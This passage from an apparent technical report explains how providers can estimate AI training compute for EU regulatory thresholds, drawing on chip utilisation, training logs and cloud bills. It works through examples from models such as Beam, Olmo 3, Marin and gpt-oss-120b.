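A provider can look up the other three inputs but has to measure or assume the utilisation, and any error in it changes the result by the same proportion. For example, the Commission's image generator with 200,000 chip-hours comes to 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP at the assumed 50%, just above the lower threshold. At 40%, it would come to 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. The Commission doesn't explain why it chose 50%, which is the top of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%, from a 2022 source.

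Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they are waiting for data from memory or other chips, or for an earlier calculation to finish. Communication also takes up parts of the chip that could otherwise compute. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 for it, according to Zhao and colleagues. Small software changes also affect utilisation. Reflection cut the time per training step by 10% by replacing a routine that was competing with the communication between its chips. Because the model and the number of operations stayed the same, utilisation rose by about 11%. A provider that makes such a change halfway through a run should treat the two halves as separate periods.

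Developers usually report utilisation as model FLOP utilisation (MFU), a measure that goes back to Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model. Enskat and Wiesner define it as

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak speed

The tokens per second come from the training logs. The operations per token are those the model mathematically requires for a forward and a backward pass, or 6 per parameter plus the operations for attention. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the same ratio, but the numerator includes all the operations the chip executes, including recomputation.

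Full recomputation repeats the 2 operations of the forward pass, so the chip executes 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. If attention is small enough to ignore, HFU is then a third higher than MFU, and an HFU of 48% corresponds to an MFU of 36%. If the chip repeats only a share r of the forward pass, the conversion is

MFU = HFU × 6 ÷ (6 + 2r)

The Commission excludes recomputation, so a provider should use MFU for the EU thresholds. Casper and colleagues would count everything the chips did, which requires HFU. The conversion can also differ between training stages of the same model. Beam's pre-training needed no recomputation, but Reflection used full recomputation for reinforcement learning on long texts.

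Developers also disagree about how to count the operations used for attention. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows the PaLM paper and adds 12 operations per token for each layer, each unit of width and each token of context. This includes the half of the attention calculation that good software skips. Counting that half makes little difference with short texts, but for the model in the first section, with a width of 16,000 and a context of 131,000 tokens, it would make the MFU 40% higher. Reflection leaves out the core attention calculation, which it estimates is about 2% of the total in pre-training.

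A more serious difficulty is that MFU already contains an operation count. A provider that enters its own measured MFU into the hardware formula gets

C = N × L × H × MFU = training time × tokens per second × operations per token

and the chips and the peak speed cancel out. What remains is the number of tokens times the operations per token, so if the provider used 6 per parameter, the result is 6ND again. Agreement between the two estimates then shows that the hours and tokens are consistent. It doesn't show that 6 was the right factor. Take the looped model whose compute is 3.4 times as high as 6ND suggests. A provider that calculates its MFU with 6ND gets a figure 3.4 times too low, and the hardware estimate repeats the error exactly.

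A hardware estimate can test whether 6ND fits a model only if the utilisation figure was not itself derived from 6ND. The figure could come from a similar model whose operation count is not in doubt, or from measurements on the chip itself.

### What monitoring tools measure

The most easily available chip measurement, the "GPU utilisation" percentage shown by standard monitoring programs such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi, is the wrong one for estimating compute. It is the share of time the chip is running some program, however slowly, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can still show 100%.

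Enskat and Wiesner compared MFU with displayed GPU utilisation in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip. When the chips processed one text at a time, MFU was around 1%, while the Nvidia chips showed a GPU utilisation of 40–55%. With 128 texts at a time, MFU rose to 28–44% and GPU utilisation levelled off near 90%. AMD's MI210 always displayed 100%, because its counter registers only whether the chip is active. The runs used small models on single chips with a slow version of attention, so their MFU values are a poor guide to large clusters. The gap between the two measures matters more, because a provider that enters a displayed 90% for a run with an MFU of 35% overestimates its compute by a factor of 2.6.

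The Commission's wording makes this mistake easy because it defines U as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation", which is the monitoring programs' name for busy time. Erben and colleagues define U more clearly, as the percentage of theoretical peak throughput achieved. They also note that the figure those programs display cannot be split between several processes on the same chip.

Counters on the tensor cores come closer to measuring the utilisation used in the formula. They record the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active, so they can distinguish a chip that is multiplying matrices from one that is waiting for data. They don't depend on parameter or token counts, so they can serve as an independent check on 6ND. The reading includes recomputation, which makes it closer to HFU than to MFU. Converting it into operations requires the number format and the clock speed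 at which the chip actually ran.

Profilers, which try to count a program's operations as it runs, need checking too. In an older experiment for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn trained 13 image-recognition networks on an Nvidia P100 and compared several counting tools. They mostly agreed on the forward pass. The only working tool that also covered the backward pass missed some operations and counted others repeatedly, in one case 16 times. After he removed the duplicates, the estimated utilisation was between 30% and 75% for most networks but below 4% for two, probably because the tool still missed some of their layers.

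An MFU figure calculated by software depends on the tool's conventions. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, calculates MFU from recorded traces of training runs and always divides by the 16-bit peak, so its figure for an 8-bit run must be multiplied by the 16-bit peak. For Google's TPU chips, it divides by the time the chips were actively computing, so multiplying its figure by all the allocated hours would overestimate compute. If a mixture-of-experts model's active parameter count is missing, the tool for GPU traces uses the total instead. For DeepSeek-V3, this would turn an MFU of 35% into more than 600%. The error might go unnoticed for a model with a smaller gap between total and active parameters.

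### Recent measurements and the cost of failures

Reflection's report on Beam contains unusually complete measurements. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, and its pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. In steady operation, the MFU was 21% of a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. That peak is for a particular variant of the chip, and the 21% applies only when the same peak is used.

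Chip and software failures forced the job to recover 103 times, about once every five hours. It took a median of 9.7 minutes to get back to the first training step and another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it was back to full speed. Reflection counts the slow periods after restarts in the average MFU, which they lower from 21% to 18%. It counts the time without useful training in the "goodput", the share of the total duration spent on steps that the final model retained, which was 77%. The other 23% includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else.

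Leaving out either correction makes a large difference:

| Calculation for Beam's pre-training | Result | Compared with 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| Steady MFU (21%) × full duration | 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 64% higher |
| Average MFU (18%) × full duration | 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 41% higher |
| Average MFU (18%) × goodput (77%) × full duration | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8% higher |
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | |

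The third calculation is close to the operation count, as expected, because Reflection calculates MFU with 6 operations per active parameter. The remaining 8% difference could come from rounding and from small differences in which parameters and hours each figure covers. Over the full 21.9 days, the chips averaged about 13% of their peak. The error in the first row is easy to make because the report's introduction says the 21% already accounts for restarts, while its later table of measurements gives 18% as the figure that includes them.

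Goodput also leaves out training steps that the job completed but lost when it went back to an earlier checkpoint. The chips carried out those operations, but the final model doesn't depend on them. The Commission's guidelines don't mention this case, but leaving out the lost steps seems consistent with a rule that counts compute contributing to the model's capabilities.

Erben and colleagues consider hardware failures a minor issue, citing an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced MFU by only about 1%. Beam's job failed less often but lost far more. Restarts alone reduced its MFU by a seventh, not counting the lost time. The losses depend on how quickly a team can detect a fault and get back to full speed. Reflection got much better at this during the run, and after it applied its fixes together in a planned restart, goodput over the last fifth of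 the steps was 92.3%. A provider should therefore check its own records before assuming a 1% loss, but it doesn't need to keep a log for every chip. Erben and colleagues expect a failure about every half hour at 100,000 chips, and they would let providers submit averages for the whole cluster.

Utilisation also varies between the stages of training one model. After pre-training, Reflection trained Beam on longer texts, and its median MFU fell to 13.7% with a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Part of the second fall is probably an artefact, because Reflection's count of operations leaves out attention. Beam's published dimensions imply that a text filling all 512,000 tokens would need more operations for attention than for everything Reflection counts. Generating rollouts in reinforcement learning also tends to use chips inefficiently, so it needs its own utilisation figure.

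A provider with no measurements can defend a default of 40% if true utilisation lies between 30% and 50%, because the error is then at most a quarter of the reported estimate, within the Commission's 30% margin. For Beam, the same default would have given three times the right answer. Large mixture-of-experts models, which are now common, send a lot of data between chips for relatively little arithmetic, so there is reason to expect more runs with utilisation below the traditional range.

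### A model with an undisclosed token count

OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 but did not say how many tokens it trained on. The standard formula therefore gives no result. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does state that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. At the 16-bit peak the ceiling is

2.1 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

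At the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical, the estimate is 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On this evidence, the model is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training in 16-bit arithmetic could not have reached that threshold even at 100% utilisation, and training in 8-bit arithmetic would have needed 67% utilisation to reach it.

The range seems too high because of the number of tokens it implies. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that the model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. Dividing the estimate by 6 × 5.1 billion gives 73 to 122 trillion tokens. That is three to five times Beam's 23.8 trillion, and at least twice the 36 trillion in the Commission's largest examples.

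OpenAI may have used that much data, but other explanations seem more likely. The chips may have run well below 30% of their peak, as Beam's did. Or the 2.1 million hours may include reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes into generating text at low utilisation. In either case, the true compute would be lower than the range suggests. At Beam's overall utilisation of 13%, it would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a much less surprising 31 trillion tokens. Long contexts could explain part of the gap without lowering the estimate, since attention adds operations but no tokens. The figure of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP looks closer to the top of a plausible range than to the bottom.

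This uncertainty has no legal consequence for gpt-oss-120b, because every plausible value lies between the two EU thresholds. The smaller gpt-oss-20b is harder to classify. OpenAI says it needed almost ten times fewer hours, which implies a little over 210,000. At 30–50% utilisation, its compute would be 2 to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, clearly above the lower threshold of 10²³, but at 13% it would be almost exactly at that threshold.

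## Rebuilding the count from training logs

OpenAI's own engineers don't need to infer the token count of gpt-oss-120b from chip-hours. Training software keeps a log while it runs and saves the model at regular intervals. A provider can reconstruct the number of tokens from these records even if nobody ever wrote down the total. It can then measure how many operations the real model needs per token and calculate

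C = steps × tokens per step × operations per token

A step is one update of the model's weights, based on one batch of text. Estimating compute from the training logs doesn't require the chips' peak speed or utilisation, and it uses the measured compute per token in place of the standard formula's "6 × parameters".

### The records

The settings file gives the plan for a run. In the training software of Marin, a project that develops language models in public, the developer has to state the batch size in sequences, the length of a sequence in tokens, and the number of steps. Multiplying the three gives the planned number of tokens. Developers don't always follow the plan. The schedule for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, covered 5.93 trillion tokens, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team stopped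 pre-training at 5.5 trillion.

The log shows how far the run got. Each line usually contains the step number, the time, the model's error on that step's batch and the speed in tokens per second. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights. If training can resume from it, it also contains the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and the data loader's position in the training data. Common optimisers count their steps, so a checkpoint can show how many steps the run had completed even if someone has renamed the file.

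Few developers publish their training logs. Ettinger and colleagues released the logs and intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, and Marin published its logs and long retrospectives on two of its models. As early as 2022, Meta released its OPT-175B model with a logbook in which engineers had noted crashes, restarts and changed settings by hand.

### From steps to tokens

Take an invented model whose last checkpoint is from step 900,000. The settings file gives a batch size of 16 million tokens, and the model needs 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The estimate is

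900,000 × 16 million × 2.4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

According to the log, the first 100,000 steps used batches of 4 million tokens. So the run processed 13.2 trillion tokens instead of 14.4 trillion, and the estimate falls to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Larger errors are possible, because developers often increase the batch size several times. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the batch size grew from about 1 million to 25 million tokens. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model started with batches of 4.2 million tokens, went to 12.6 million after about 2.8 trillion tokens, and finished with 16.8 million. The published totals imply that the run took about 1.4 million steps. Multiplying that by the final batch size gives 24 trillion tokens, almost twice the 12.75 trillion that Marin reports.

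Marin wrote its retrospective after the run and warns that it may contain minor inaccuracies. One passage describes the first increase in batch size as 50% and another as threefold. The threefold figure must be right, because a later phase at that batch size took 79,500 steps to process a trillion tokens, which is 12.6 million per step. The last phase covers 1.65 trillion tokens according to its start and end points, but 1.34 trillion according to the text. This discrepancy leaves the total uncertain by about 2%, and resolving it would require the log or the checkpoints.

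The retrospective on Marin's 32-billion-parameter model gives the batch size for every step, so anyone can recalculate the total. All sequences were 4,096 tokens long. The first 80,000 steps break down as follows:

| Steps | Sequences per step | Tokens per step | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18,499 | 8,192 | 33.6 million | 0.621 trillion |
| 18,500 to 21,009 | 7,680 | 31.5 million | 0.079 trillion |
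| 21,010 to 79,999 | 8,192 | 33.6 million | 1.979 trillion |
| Total | | | 2.679 trillion |

The batch shrank for a while because Marin lost one of its four groups of chips and needed a batch size divisible by three. Another 112,000 steps at the full batch size bring the total to 6.437 trillion tokens, the figure Marin states. Marin writes the full batch as "32Mi" tokens, where Mi stands for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Reading this as 32 million makes the total almost 5% too low.

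Batch sizes in a log can also refer to a single chip. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on 512 chips with 512 sequences per batch, so a per-chip log would show a batch size of one. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the full batch size for pre-training, but not for the later long-text stage, in which groups of eight chips shared each sequence. In that stage, 256 chips processed 64 sequences per step, or two per group. A per-chip log would show two, and multiplying by 256 would give 512 sequences, eight times the actual number.

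That stage also used sequences of 65,536 tokens instead of 8,192. The team used an eighth as many sequences per step, so each step still processed 4.2 million tokens. A provider that multiplies the new number of sequences by the old length would count only an eighth of the stage's tokens. The change is easy to spot if the log includes speed, which fell from 7,700 to 4,000 tokens per second per chip.

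Step counters may restart at each stage of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models' language abilities develop during training, lists the step numbers of the Olmo 3 checkpoints it tested. The last are 1,413,814 for the first stage, 47,600 for the second and 11,921 for the third. The list doesn't give the model's size, but the numbers fit the 7-billion-parameter version. Multiplied by that model's batch sizes, they give 5.93 trillion, 99.8 billion and 50.0 billion tokens, close to the 5.93 trillion, 100 billion and 50 billion that Ettinger and colleagues report. Using only the final checkpoint's step number would give 50 billion tokens for a model trained on more than 6 trillion.

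### Measuring the cost per token

To measure the cost per token, the provider runs a profiler on one step of the real model and divides the result by the number of tokens in that step. It should repeat the measurement whenever the architecture or the sequence length changes. Three common tools count in different ways:

| Tool | How it counts | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's FLOP counter | Applies a formula to each large operation that the program calls, in both passes | Gives zero for custom kernels without a formula; includes recomputation; counts the half of attention that good software skips |
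| DeepSpeed profiler (Microsoft) | Counts the forward pass and assumes that the backward pass costs twice as much | Misses many custom kernels; overestimates the cost of frozen parameters; lists multiply-adds next to FLOP, which invites mix-ups |
| XLA cost analysis (Google's compiler) | Adds up the operations in the compiled program | Can count a loop once even if it runs many times; often gives zero for custom kernels; includes recomputation; may cover only one chip's share |

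A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip, and developers write custom ones to speed up computation-heavy steps. Olmo 3 uses custom kernels for attention and the output layer. By a rough hand count, these two parts account for about 15% of the 7-billion-parameter model's operations, so a tool that counts zero operations for both would underestimate its compute by that much. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model also used a custom attention kernel. PyTorch lets developers add formulas for counting the missing operations, and with the other tools the provider can add the operations by hand.

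Loops cause the largest errors with XLA, because many programs describe one layer and repeat it, and a profiler may count that layer only once. A hand count shows whether this has happened. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model has 31.2 billion weights across its 64 layers, and its output layer adds about 0.7 billion. At 6 operations per weight, that makes 1.91 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and attention over 4,096 tokens adds about 0.08 × 10¹¹, for a total of about 2.0 × 10¹¹. A profiler that counted only one of the 64 layers would give roughly 7 × 10⁹, which is clearly too low. Multiplying the correct total by 6.437 trillion training tokens gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

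Smaller errors are harder to notice, but Hobbhahn's experiments suggest some simple tests. Doubling the batch size should double the count, and in his experiments the faulty profiler failed this test for some networks. The count for the backward pass should also be about twice that for the forward pass, unless some parameters are frozen. Three of the packages he tested covered only the forward pass and counted each multiply-and-add pair as one operation, so using their result as the training compute would give a sixth of the right answer. Running the tool on a single matrix multiplication, where the right answer is known, shows whether it counts each pair as one operation or two.

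The Commission excludes recomputation, so the provider should switch it off for the profiled step. The model may then no longer fit in memory. In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every block of layers cut the memory needed for intermediate results by almost two thirds. If the model doesn't fit, the provider can profile one version with two layers and another with three. The difference is the operation count for one layer, which the provider can add to the three-layer total for each remaining layer. The recomputation setting can also change during a run. Marin adjusted it when it moved its 32-billion-parameter model to older chips, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). This probably changed the number of operations the chips executed per token, but not the number that counts for the EU thresholds.

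Counts for mixture-of-experts models also need a check for padding. The router rarely sends the same number of tokens to each expert, so some software adds empty rows to make the batches equal in size. Tao and colleagues avoid computing these rows, but a profiler that calculates from array sizes may still count them.

Olmo 3 shows why sequence length matters. In three quarters of its layers, a token can only attend to the previous 4,096 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, attention adds about 12% to the standard formula's estimate with texts of 8,192 tokens and about 40% with texts of 65,536. A tool that assumes full attention in every layer would add more than 120% for the longer texts. The error would hardly affect Olmo 3's total, because those texts made up less than 1% of its training tokens.

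### Repeated steps and abandoned branches

After a crash, the software repeats the steps since the last checkpoint, so the chip-hours include both attempts but the final step number includes only one. In the log, the step number jumps back while the timestamps keep increasing. Suppose the invented model saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and crashed 100 times. It would repeat 250 steps per crash on average, or 25,000 in total, which is almost 3% of the run.

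To count the tokens that went into the final model, a provider should use only the last log entry for each step number. Tao and colleagues did this for the run with the growing batch size, whose published log combines 26 segments. The entries left out of the count are still worth saving, because they account for part of the difference between this count and an estimate from chip-hours.

Some steps appear only once in the log but have no effect on the model. Marin's software skipped unusually large updates after the chips had already done the forward and backward passes. On a strict reading, the EU's lower threshold excludes these steps because it covers only compute that contributes to parameter updates, but they are normally too rare to matter.

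An abandoned branch looks like a long crash in the logs because training resumes from an earlier step. After 80,000 steps, training of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model became unstable. The team tried to rescue it with a repaired optimiser state and then with a different optimiser, gave up on both, and went back to step 80,000 with a modified architecture. Later the team trained from step 160,000 to step 192,000, found test questions in the training data and a flaw in the shuffling, and repeated all 32,000 steps with better data. Two checkpoints are therefore numbered 192,000, and only one belongs to the released model.

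The first attempt at those 32,000 steps used 1.074 trillion tokens, or about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which alone is twice the EU's lower threshold. Because of this attempt, the chips processed at least 17% more tokens than the released model's history contains. Leaving it out of the count seems right under the Commission's rules, because Marin kept only the lessons from it.

Records of failed attempts are often worse than those of the main run. Marin's summary table lists about 0.02 trillion tokens for the rescue attempts at step 80,000, but the roughly 2,000 steps listed next to that figure would have used 0.067 trillion at the full batch size. But Marin's software makes branches easy to find, because each run has a version label and a new label creates a new run without overwriting the old one.

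If the developer merges branches trained in parallel, the final step number gives too low a count. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues trained two copies in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and merged them. Each copy's counter shows 100 billion tokens, but the Commission's rule on merged models requires counting both. This brings the total, including the long-context stage, to 5.8 trillion tokens instead of 5.7 trillion. If the developer instead averages several checkpoints from a single run, the provider counts the run only once because, as Erben and colleagues point out, each checkpoint already includes the training before it.

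### Padding and partly masked text

Pre-training software usually joins texts together until they fill a sequence. In fine-tuning, developers often put one conversation in each sequence and fill the rest with padding, meaning tokens without content. For a million conversations averaging 700 tokens, each padded to 4,096, batch size times sequence length gives a total of 4.1 billion tokens, of which only 0.7 billion are text. The padding adds nothing to the model's capabilities, so the Commission's general rule suggests leaving it out. A provider can estimate the share of padding by counting the other tokens in a few batches. Fine-tuning is usually a small share of total compute, so a provider far from a threshold can skip this step and include the padding.

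Logs can also undercount tokens. When developers train a model on conversations, they often calculate the loss only on the answers, and some logs then count only the answer tokens. The network still uses compute to process the questions, so the provider has to add those tokens to the count.

### Filling a gap

If part of a log is missing, the checkpoints on either side still give the number of steps in between. That is enough if the batch size stayed the same. If it changed during the gap, the provider can use the checkpoints' timestamps.

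Suppose the invented model's log is missing between steps 90,000 and 110,000, and the batch size rose from 4 million to 16 million tokens during that time. The 20,000 steps used at least 80 billion and at most 320 billion tokens. The two checkpoints are 23 hours apart, and the log shows a speed of 2.5 million tokens per second both before and after the gap. The estimate is

23 × 3,600 × 2.5 million ≈ 207 billion tokens

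This places the change at around step 99,400. It actually happened at step 100,000, or 200 billion tokens. The estimate is off because the job stopped for about 45 minutes after a crash. The remaining error is 0.05% of the whole run.

The method is less accurate for a whole run. The larger Olmo 3 model trained for about 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024, at a reported 1,960 tokens per second per chip. Multiplying chips, time and speed gives 6.9 trillion tokens, 25% more than the actual 5.5 trillion. The durations include crashes and other interruptions, and the speed is from the end of the stage, after the team had made improvements. A provider filling a gap in the logs should therefore use the speed recorded just before or after the gap and subtract any downtime the scheduler shows.

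The time of each checkpoint should come from data inside the checkpoint or from the scheduler where possible, because copying a checkpoint to another disk can replace the file's original date. Even the original date can be slightly late, since software such as Olmo's continues training while it writes the file.

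## Working from cloud bills and energy records

A provider that has lost all its training logs can use records kept outside its engineering team. Its finance department keeps the cloud company's invoices, usually for several years because tax rules require it. The cloud company has copies, which regulators may be able to request, and the electricity utility keeps its meter readings. These records survive when the provider shuts down a cluster or the team that ran it leaves.

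Cloud bills and energy records both give chip-hours, which the provider still has to multiply by the chips' peak speed and utilisation to get compute. Bills are better suited to rented chips, because a cloud customer rarely has access to electricity readings. A provider that owns its chips has no rental bills, so it can use energy records instead.

### From an invoice to chip-hours

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) notes that large cloud companies typically bill customers who train models by the number of chips and the hours of use. A detailed invoice therefore contains the chip-hours, and the provider can ignore the prices but needs to check the unit, because many invoices count machines. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out H100s in machines of eight, so 100,000 machine-hours are 800,000 chip-hours. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks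 for ML pricing* lists the price per machine next to the price per chip, and mixing up the two causes an eightfold error.

What a line item covers can change. Until October 2025, the cloud company Nebius billed H100s, ordinary processors and memory as separate items. It now charges for all three in one item, at the same total price. Dividing the GPU line of an older invoice by today's combined price therefore gives too few hours. Storage, support and tax have to be subtracted before dividing, and payments for tokens from another company's model have to be converted separately.

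Whether the billed hours match the hours of use depends on the contract. Nebius charges for a machine's chips by the second, and only while the machine is running. AWS charges the full price of a reserved block when the customer buys it, so the invoice can fall in an earlier month or financial year than the training. That invoice also includes any reserved hours the customer never used.

### Working back from a total

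Sometimes only the total is left, for example as an entry in the company's accounts. Suppose a provider finds a charge of $12 million for H100s and knows that it paid $2.40 per chip-hour. That makes 5 million chip-hours. Its project codes show that 20% went to idle reservations, inference (running finished models for users) and other projects, which leaves 4 million. At the 16-bit peak and a utilisation of 38%, the estimate is

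4 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.38 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the provider knows only that the price was between $1.80 and $3.60, the estimate ranges from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each end is a third away from the midpoint of 5.4 × 10²⁴, so uncertainty about the price alone exceeds the Commission's 30% margin. The whole range is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, which the estimate would reach only at a price of about $1.30.

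If the price per chip-hour changed during the run, the provider should divide each month's bill by that month's price and add up the results. For example, if it spent $6 million at $2 per chip-hour and another $6 million at $3, it bought 3 million chip-hours and then 2 million, for a total of 5 million. Dividing the $12 million by the simple average price of $2.50 gives 4.8 million, which is 4% too low.

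### What an H100-hour costs

Real prices vary much more widely than $1.80 to $3.60. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a market in which buyers and sellers negotiate most rentals privately, for terms of six months or longer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange such deals, surveys more than 100 market participants every month. By its index, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

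Advertised prices are higher than transaction prices. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius raised its price for renting without a commitment from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. Nebius also offers H100s from $0.79 if the customer lets it interrupt the job (*AI Cloud pricing*). AWS is more expensive, at $55.04 per hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $6.88 per chip, according to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* (2026), a third-party price calculator. For reserved blocks, Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* (2026) reports an increase from $5.19 to $5.97 per chip between August and October.

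The table shows how many chip-hours the same $12 million would buy at each price.

| Type of rental | Price per H100-hour | Chip-hours for $12 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, no commitment, April 2026 | $6.88 | 1.7 million | Holori |
| AWS, reserved block, October 2026 | $5.97 | 2.0 million | Westenberg |
| Nebius, no commitment, October 2026 | $4.50 | 2.7 million | Nebius |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | 3.4 million | EconoTimes |
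| Index of transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | 4.4 million | EconoTimes |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 5.1 million | SemiAnalysis |
| Nebius, interruptible, lowest price | $0.79 | 15.2 million | Nebius |

A provider should take its price from its own contract if possible. Using a list price usually makes the estimate too low, because the provider probably paid less. A provider that negotiated $1.70 per chip-hour but used AWS's list price of $6.88 would report about a quarter of its real chip-hours. Near a threshold, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

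If the contract sets a discount instead of a price, the provider needs the list price from when the chips were used. Large customers usually get a percentage off the public price, so their cost moves with it, as InfoQ (2026) notes in its coverage of a 15% increase by AWS. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 45% for its H100 machines from June 2025. A provider that applied the new price to a bill from May could overestimate its chip-hours by 80%. Prices have mostly risen since then. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article, cites data showing that H100 rents rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to almost $3 by August.

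S&P Global Energy has started daily price assessments for the H100 and three newer chips, which will improve price records. But the assessments cover only publicly available services without a long commitment, so they would not replace a lost contract.

### Prepaid and owned chips

When a customer pays for part of a contract in advance, its later monthly bills understate the chip-hours it uses. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, the data-centre company IREN mentions a five-year contract in which the customer paid about 90% of the cost of the chips in advance. Suppose a customer signs a five-year contract worth $100 million at $2.50 per chip-hour and pays $40 million up front. It gets about 667,000 chip-hours a month, but its monthly invoice is only $1 million, and dividing that by $2.50 gives 400,000 chip-hours. The provider should instead divide the value of the whole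 contract by the price per chip-hour, then multiply by the fraction of the term that the customer spent training the model.

Cloud credits cause a similar problem. A start-up that pays with free credits may have an invoice for almost nothing, even though it lists millions of chip-hours of usage.

For owned chips, purchase invoices are more useful than costs because they show how many chips the provider bought and when they arrived. If the provider had 4,096 chips during a 60-day run, the run used at most 5.9 million chip-hours.

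Dividing the hardware's purchase price by a rental price would give a very inaccurate estimate of chip-hours. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware OpenAI used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the training run cost $40 million, counting only energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Depreciation in a company's accounts is a poor guide too, because it depends on how long the company expects the chips to last, which some put at about three years and others at six. For the same chips and the same yearly charge, assuming three years instead of six implies twice the cost per hour and therefore half as many chip-hours.

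A company may also charge its own teams an internal price for its chips. Cottier and colleagues find that cost estimates based on cloud prices are on average twice as high as those based on the cost of owning the hardware. Dividing an internal charge by a cloud price could therefore undercount the chip-hours by half.

### How much of the bill was training

In the invented bill, the 20% share for other work came from project codes. Without them, that share is hard to guess. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. If the bill for 5 million chip-hours covered the whole development, the final run would have used between 1.25 million and 4.2 million chip-hours. At the median it would have used 2.3 million, and the estimate would fall from 5.4 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

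The evidence for this ratio is thin. For GPT-3, the smaller versions alone bring it to 1.14, and the true value is almost certainly higher. Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, about 63% of the compute went into smaller models. The ratio also includes fine-tuning, which the Commission counts, and abandoned experiments, which it doesn't. A provider should therefore use it only as a last resort, preferably as a range.

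### Checking the method against known bills

Cottier and colleagues estimate training cost by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price, the reverse of a provider working out compute from a bill. If a developer hasn't published its chip-hours, they calculate them from the training compute and the speed the chips achieved. An outsider who converts one of these cost estimates back into compute may therefore just recover the compute estimate it was based on.

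They normally use the list price for a three-year commitment, even if the training took only weeks, because quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below the public prices. That price may now be too high. In April 2026, AWS's three-year price was about $5.05 per H100-hour according to Holori, roughly twice the one-year contract price in SemiAnalysis's index for March.

They could test their costs on only two models, because few developers publish both the chip-hours and the price. The same data show how well the conversion works in reverse:

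- BLOOM's largest model took 1.16 million hours on A100 chips. The project cost about $3 million, including experiments. At the price Cottier and colleagues use, about $1.71, that is 1.75 million chip-hours, or 51% too many. They estimate the final run's share of the cost at $1.2 million, which would buy only 700,000 hours, or 40% too few.
- OPT-175B cost $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million in total. Cottier and colleagues estimate $1.5 million for the same run. Dividing the actual bill by their price therefore gives about a third too many chip-hours.

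The conversion was off by at least 30% for both models. For BLOOM, separating out the final run didn't help because the assumed price was too high. Two models are a small sample, but they suggest that an estimate based on a bill is unlikely to fall within the Commission's 30% margin unless the price is known.

### Compute cost as a legal test

If a law used a cost threshold, this uncertainty about prices would make it unclear who has to comply. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing when training began. A separate, lower threshold would have applied to developers who trained such a model further.

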